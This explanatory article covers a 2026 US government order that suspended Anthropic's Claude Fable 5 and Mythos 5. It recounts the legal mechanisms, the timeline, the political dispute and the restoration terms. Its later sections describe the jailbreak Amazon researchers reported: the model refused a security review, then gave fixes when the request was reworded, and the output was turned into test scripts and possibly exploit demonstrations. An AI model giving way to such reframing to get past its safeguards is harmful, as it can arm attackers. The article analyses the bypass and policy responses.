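# Government shutdown of deployed AI models after third-party safety findings

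## How a government can switch off an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's protections. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore public access to Fable 5 until 1 July. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) observed that no government had previously enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

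The Commerce Department's letter is a suspension order, a binding government act that stops or limits access to a system already in use. Privacy regulators and road-safety agencies have issued others. Whether such an order can work depends first on where the model runs.

### Hosted models and published weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Many leading developers keep the weights private and sell hosted access. The customer sends a request from an app or a program to a data centre, where the model computes a reply to send back. The customer never sees the weights or the source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases much of its legal argument on this fact.

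Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider controls, and the provider can refuse any of them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model. Discontinuing the model is technically the crudest of these, since it requires nothing of users and leaves them nothing to recover. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and pulled both models within hours. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

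A provider can also switch off a service for only some users, but it has to pick them out by their accounts or by roughly where their connections come from. When Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked connections from Italian internet addresses and showed those visitors a notice, which ISACA, an association of IT professionals, later quoted. A connection's location doesn't reveal the user's citizenship, so a provider can't use it to distinguish a French engineer working in Ohio from an American there.

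A government can switch off a model only while its weights remain under the developer's control. A thief who copied them could run the model whatever the developer or government did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

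Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta and, for some models, OpenAI in the United States. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer has none of a host's powers over that copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back.

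A government would still have a few options for limiting the use of a dangerous open model. It could press the platforms where most people find these files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined users would find a copy elsewhere or already have one. A government could also restrict the use of computers to run the model. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, which suggests that there may be fairly few operators worth regulating. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, find it easy to imagine the United States banning an open model from American servers. Such a ban would not cover servers abroad or retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

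A host that discovers a flaw in a model can also fix it for all its users at once, while a developer that has published the weights can only offer an update, which users may ignore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a capability that a government switches off in a hosted model could be running on private machines within a year.

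### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some work inside the model. Developers can remove hazardous material from its training data, and they train it to decline certain requests. Others work outside it. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, scan requests and replies and block suspicious ones, and further checks review past use for patterns of abuse. Anthropic used several such layers on Fable 5, reasoning that someone who gets past one will probably face another. The outer layers depend on whoever hosts the model, so someone who runs downloaded weights can leave them out. With some further training, that person can often remove the model's refusals too.

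A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Nobody knows how to rule jailbreaks out. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, so attackers keep finding new attacks that work. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance. The company was defending its product, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published four months earlier, had reached much the same view.

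A developer can add protection by making its model refuse more requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, which left a wide margin between what the model would answer and what would do real damage. The strict filters inconvenienced users. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked the model "What is protein?" and was switched to a less capable one.

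A government learns very little from the news that somebody has jailbroken a model. It also needs to know what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, how reliably it works, and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to measure any of this. Anthropic has since published a draft scale with five levels of severity.

### Who finds the danger, and how a government hears of it

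A third-party finding is evidence of a danger reported by someone other than the developer or the government that acts on it. Business partners are well placed to produce one because they often get early or unusually deep access. Amazon, for instance, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rival firms have the expertise and an obvious motive. Google is both a rival and a partner, since it builds models that compete with Claude and also offers Claude to its cloud customers.

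Academics test models for research. Campaign groups tend to look at consumer products and at harms the public will recognise without technical explanation. Public institutes also test models, sometimes before release. Anthropic names the UK's AI Security Institute among those that examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, so when the department acts on CAISI's evidence, the finding does not come from a third party.

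A third party's interests do not determine whether its safety finding is true, but they give a government reason to run the test again itself before acting on the finding, especially if the third party competes with the company whose model it tested.

Safety findings reach governments rather haphazardly. Gizmodo reported that in the June case, officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heard about the Amazon research from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), the Italian authority opened its inquiry into ChatGPT on its own initiative after heavy press coverage and a data breach that exposed users' conversations. More orderly channels exist, but several of them rely on the developer to report. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Anthropic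 promised after the June order to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, though those reports go to Anthropic first.

### The legal forms of a shutdown

Governments that wanted to stop an AI system have mostly used powers that legislators wrote with something else in mind.

American export law allows the Commerce Department to require a single company to get the government's permission, in the form of a licence, before doing something. The department can impose this requirement through a private notice called an is-informed letter. Just Security describes regular use of these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A company can also make an export without sending anything abroad. If it shares controlled technology with a foreigner who is in the United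 States, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's home country.

A privacy regulator can impose a data-processing ban, which stops a company from handling personal data. DataGuidance's *Italy* (2023) records that the Italian authority relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, to do this. A chatbot can hardly serve people without processing what they type, so the ban also restricts the service.

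In a network block, the government orders the companies that carry internet traffic to stop their customers from reaching a site or app. This does not require the AI provider's cooperation, so it is attractive against a foreign firm with no local office, although users can often get round it by disguising their location. In the Italian case, the Associated Press (2023) said it was unclear how the country would block ChatGPT nationwide. Italy never had to work this out, because OpenAI blocked access itself.

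A regulator can suspend a permit only where the law already requires one, as California law does for driverless cars. Once the permit is suspended, the operator may no longer run the service.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission recall general-purpose AI models. A product recall requires a manufacturer to withdraw or repair products already on the market. Software can be repaired through an update, so the owner of a recalled product may be able to keep it.

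A judge issues a court injunction at the request of a party, which must make a case for it. An injunction can also halt a government order that a company or its customers dispute. Eleven days after the June order, a firm called Legion Legaltech challenged it in court.

Finally, the government can make an informal request, which has no legal force and so is not a suspension order. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a bar on public release in what seems to be the same episode. The difference may be small in practice, because a company has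 little reason to test whether it is free to decline a request if the official making it could follow up with a binding letter.

### Orders to shut down, and orders that amount to one

Neither the Italian order of 2023 nor the American order of 2026 required a company to shut its model down for the public. The Italian authority restricted the processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to the whole country. The US Commerce Department required a licence before foreign nationals could use two models. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, which Anthropic called the order's "net effect".

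When an order restricts a group of users whom the company cannot identify, the number of people who lose access depends on the limits of the company's own systems. Anthropic's American customers lost Fable 5 although the order did not cover them, and they might have kept it if the company had held verified records of nationality. In any lawsuit, a judge will ask whether the department had the power to require this licence, which is a separate question from whether it could lawfully have closed the service to everyone. Responsibility is also less clear than it would be under an order to close the whole service, because each side can attribute the shutdown to the other.

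It is unclear how far the order's effect departed from what the government intended. By Anthropic's account, an order about foreigners took the product away from everyone. Sacks says the government had already asked Anthropic to fix the model or take it down, which would make a worldwide shutdown close to what officials originally wanted.

### Reactive regulation and standards set in advance

A standard set in advance is a published rule that specifies what a system must satisfy and what follows if it does not. For example, a manufacturer has to show in trials that a drug is safe before patients can have it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, has called for a similar regime for AI models. Companies sometimes write such rules for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a level of risk at which the company will halt further development until it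 has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind.

Reactive regulation is government action prompted by a finding or an incident, without a prior rule on when and how to act. The government may well have held the power to act for years. Congress passed the export control statute in 2018, so if the statute covers hosted models, the Commerce Department had the authority long before Fable 5. But Anthropic had no published test for how serious a jailbreak had to be before the department would step in, or for what repair would satisfy it. Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter".

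A government can set out rules or procedures in advance and still intervene case by case after a model is released. In Italy, the privacy regulation had required OpenAI since well before 2023 to have a lawful basis for using personal data and to tell people what it did with them. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked whether OpenAI met those duties only after the press coverage and the breach. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) announced on 12 April, nearly two weeks after the order, which measures OpenAI had to adopt by the end of the month to have the restriction lifted. In the United States, the White House issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. According to Anthropic, government testers had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch on 9 June. The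 Commerce Department's letter arrived three days after the launch.

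## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

### Before the launch

American security officials had begun to lose confidence in Anthropic before the public could use Fable 5. In April 2026 the company announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers acquired similar tools. Glasswing began with 12 American partners and grew quickly, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more.

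One of the newcomers was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before imposing them. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut the company off without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the Post is right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

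Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners with fewer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model.

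Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it. In a weaker account from the company's side, officials received several notices of the release date and didn't object. On the administration's side, several sources told Fox Business, for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the government had warned Anthropic it would treat the release as the first test of the executive order of 2 June.

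### From Amazon's call to the letter

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days and found prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan, who attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon, also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

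The warning may have been less accidental than this account suggests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

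An Anthropic source told Axios that a government official telephoned the company at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and gave it ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". People close to the company gave Fortune and Fox Business the same deadline. Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, in *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, attributed it to two people familiar with the discussions, without saying which side they were on. The ninety-minute deadline is therefore fairly well supported, although no official confirmed it on the record in these accounts.

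The ninety-minute deadline came from the telephone call at one o'clock, not from the Commerce Department's letter, and it expired at about 2:30 p.m. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 at about ten that night. Anthropic's executives were arguing with members of the cabinet during the roughly nine hours between the first demand the company acknowledges and the shutdown. Officials say their efforts began earlier. One told Axios that they had spent hours "early Friday" trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. That account is inconsistent with a first call at one o'clock, and nobody has published call records that would settle the question.

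Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted this passage from Bloomberg. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that he said he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the danger. These accounts can both be accurate, since Lutnick could name the people he feared without explaining what the jailbreak would let them do.

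### Why Americans lost access too

The order technically allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. But the phrase "wherever located" meant that it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to check in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

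Business accounts made the problem harder. An American company that buys access to Claude may employ foreign engineers, so even a verified American customer could have put Anthropic in breach of the order. When the Commerce Department later began restoring organisations' access, it exempted their foreign employees by name.

A US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) supports the suspicion that the government wanted a worldwide shutdown. The official said that Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on President Trump's instructions to tell him the letter was coming. Amodei called back that night, having realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. The account comes from a single unnamed official, but it is consistent with the demand Anthropic says it received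 at one o'clock, which was to take the models down and did not mention foreigners. This evidence suggests that the order referred to nationality because export law deals with foreigners, even though officials wanted the models off for everyone.

### What the government said, and what Anthropic said

David Sacks gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, Amodei was asked to fix the flaw or withdraw the model but replied that the jailbreak was not serious, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed export controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after years of urging everyone else to put safety first. He argued that any bypass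 that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, and said the next move was Anthropic's.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of the post, which Sacks opened by saying he had spoken to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. His account was at least partly secondhand. Other officials, nearly all unnamed, gave much the same account in angrier terms. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's report that senior White House officials called export controls a last resort after they had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. An official complained to Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and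 could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within fifteen minutes.

Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had found what it believed was the report behind the order, and concluded that other public models could do the same things. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, but repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

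The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and kept it available until the letter came, but its side denies that it ever refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included only the request to pull the model and no details of the flaw. A fix was probably not possible that afternoon, since the classifier that eventually satisfied the government took more than two weeks of work with its testers. If the deadline was real, withdrawing the model was probably the only way to meet the demand to "fix it or take it down".

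The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks Anthropic should have agreed to take Fable 5 offline, even though he also thinks there was no real jailbreak and the order was a serious mistake. He argues that a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference until people can examine the evidence. Withdrawing the model for a weekend would have harmed Anthropic far less than the order did, but the company could not have known this at two in the afternoon, and a firm that gives in to an unexplained phone call can expect more of them.

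Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not identify the group or establish how the White House had learned of it, and Anthropic said that officials never mentioned the subject in their talks about the jailbreak. A better classifier on Fable 5 would address a jailbreak, but it would not stop a Glasswing partner from letting the wrong people use Mythos.

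In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said at the hearing, which S&P Global (2026) covered. Asked whether his bureau had carried out that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official had likewise told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, so the government had at most about a day to run any tests in response to Amazon's warning before the order.

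### The Pentagon dispute and the charge of retaliation

Many observers suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic over a dispute that began in the autumn of 2025. The Pentagon was then negotiating to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

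The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal risk designation followed within days. Until then, the United States had applied such labels to firms from countries it regards as adversaries.

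Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the results have differed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one label on 26 March. In Washington, an appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. Both rulings still stood in June. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions. She relied heavily on officials' actions at the time. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger, and his department kept negotiating for a contract afterwards.

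Four weeks later the Washington court upheld the other label by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

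None of these rulings concerns the June order, which came from another department under another statute, but they do give the suspicion some basis. If the US official who spoke to Axios is right, Trump directed the June action as well as the February one. Officials in June also often talked about the company's attitude. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one told Axios, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak. Officials resented Anthropic's choice of an outside expert whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat", which seems to have little to do with a model's security.

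There is good evidence on the other side. Sacks and a White House official both denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon. The White House had led the repair of relations after the February rupture, and Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had brought Anthropic back into discussions. Amazon, which raised the alarm, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had nothing obvious to gain from hurting it. Officials also had a separate grievance over the Korean company. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well, even though its chief executive had sat beside Trump at a summit the week before.

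The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best argument that the order wasn't retaliation, but it came two weeks later, when critics were already objecting that the government had singled out one company, and it was a request made before release. An administration official had said from the start that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The published evidence doesn't establish retaliation, but it does show that officials distrusted Anthropic and said so. That distrust would explain why they moved from a phone call to export controls in an afternoon.

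### Customers, foreign staff and allies

Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. Still, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called the loss "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters, who had had Fable 5 for three days. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had already been using it.

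The order made it an offence for Anthropic to let its foreign employees use the models it had built, which many of them needed for their work. They waited two weeks for an exemption.

Losing Mythos probably mattered more to allied governments than losing Fable. Many were already relying on it to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The essay notes that a week before the order, the administration insisted in a presidential memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The administration then compelled Anthropic to do something very similar to America's allies. It also restricted people using the model for defence, because it had no other way to stop others from using it for attack.

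Several European politicians treated the shutdown as a warning against depending on foreign AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called it a "wake-up call" and said that a nation which depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. In London, Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's own regulators for putting safety ahead of building anything. Advocates of "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under national control, had made their case long before the order, but now they had an example. Five days after the shutdown, Trump and Amodei attended the same round table at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, where Amodei reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

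### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already dealt with the problem and was only adjusting the details, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and told it to do more. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, then resumed with Tom Brown, a co-founder with a technical background, in a leading role. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amodei had stepped back and that this reduced the friction, while one of Axios's sources insisted that he had stayed involved throughout.

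The order was much easier to impose than to lift. A single department could switch the models off in a day. Kessler told Congress that letters of this kind don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that this one had not gone through interagency review. Lifting the order took the approval of one agency head after another, and the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office all took part in the technical discussions.

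On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that there had been "significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could regain access to Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. The permission also covered the foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

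He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on Tuesday 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on Wednesday 1 July, after more than eighteen days offline. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. Foreign institutions that had been using Mythos 5 to defend their networks were therefore still waiting for access, even though the licence requirement no longer applied.

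### The terms

Lutnick gave three conditions for lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models as well as these two, and to tell the government about any malicious activity. Rinehart (2026), a critic of the order, quotes these conditions in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* and calls them "the terms of the surrender".

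Anthropic set out its side in four commitments, which it presented as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation:

1. **Access before release.** When a new model materially advances abilities that bear on national security, designated agencies will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can run their own tests before broad release, with Anthropic staff assigned to help them.
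2. **Sharing information about safeguards.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government quickly, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. Agencies will also see its reports on threats before publication.
3. **Joint research.** Dedicated Anthropic teams will work on priorities shared with the government, and the company will supply a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
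4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary standard of security and evaluation for all developers of frontier models.

The two versions overlap but do not fully match. Anthropic promises to let officials test its future models before release, but does not promise to wait for their approval. Lutnick's reference to "releases" could mean that the government expects a say in when a model comes out. Neither text includes a threshold for intervention, and none had been published in June. In the letter that Sobhan describes, Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if the company failed to keep its commitments.

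## What the third-party finding showed, and how severe it was

Neither Amazon nor the government has published the report that led to the order. Outsiders know its contents mainly from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, to whom Anthropic sent a copy. Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and publicly opposed the department's order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

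### What Amazon's researchers reported

According to Moussouris, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, added new code containing flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and one of Anthropic's Opus models to review it all for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked for repairs instead, and Fable 5 supplied them. The researchers turned the output into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several further steps by hand.

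Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Programmers have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argues that removing this ability from a model would make it worse at defence. But Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses, by comparing the original code with the repaired version, and then attack systems that still run the original. Moussouris herself said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that someone could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable.

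Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On the night of the order, Anthropic had mentioned only the discovery of "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". That statement may have left out the detail that worried officials most. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the model's ability to write proofs of concept seemed to be what had alarmed the White House.

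*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) records Stamos's explanation of how a proof of concept falls short of an attack. He said a Mythos user can submit a very large body of code, such as the whole core of the Linux operating system, let the model search it for hours, and then ask for a complete chain of working exploits. Stamos said Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this. He probably knew of Amazon's claims secondhand, since Moussouris wrote that week that her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

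### What officials concluded

Officials considered the finding more serious. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how to reach portions of Mythos that posed a national security threat, which matches Sacks's public account. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic's comparison with other public models did not persuade officials, who maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

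So the officials seem to have judged the finding by the model behind the safeguards. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, a way past Fable's safeguards would, on this view, give access to Mythos, regardless of what the person who found it had obtained.

The government has not published a technical account that would let anyone check this reasoning. Krikorian complains in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that there was no published technical finding and no independent review, and says the administration told its own testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, whose Firefox team had used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release, so he had seen firsthand how useful these models are for defense.

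### Anthropic's replication tests

Anthropic tested less capable models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and the company names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

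This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Attackers could have gotten them from another model, and Stamos says that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would have answered without any trick. Anthropic ran the tests itself and published no success rates or numbers of attempts. Still, Amazon and the government both have the report and could easily check the claim, and neither has publicly disputed it.

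The tests cannot show how much further Fable 5 would have gone, because tasks that Haiku 4.5 can complete are too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Some of the flaws were public knowledge, so they may have been in the models' training data. Finding out whether the bypass gave access to Mythos's special abilities would require testing it on problems that only Mythos can solve.

Zvi proposes an experiment using real, unpatched code in which Mythos was able to find a vulnerability and build an exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the code through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, while others would attack it with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 user does no better than the others, the bypass gave no extra help. Neither side has published such a test.

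The size of the gap between Mythos and its rivals also limits how much harm a complete bypass could have done. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. One extra success in ten attempts is weak evidence of any gap. But Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. By the company's own account, then, Fable 5's safeguards were guarding a capability worth protecting.

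### The experts' letter and the best reply to it

On Sunday 14 June, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". More than 40 people had signed by that evening and about 100 by the next day, including employees of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos.

The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said AI systems had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year. They argued that Amazon's technique had only enabled secure code review, which other American models and at least one Chinese model would also perform. They believed the order took the best tools away from defenders while leaving attackers many alternatives.

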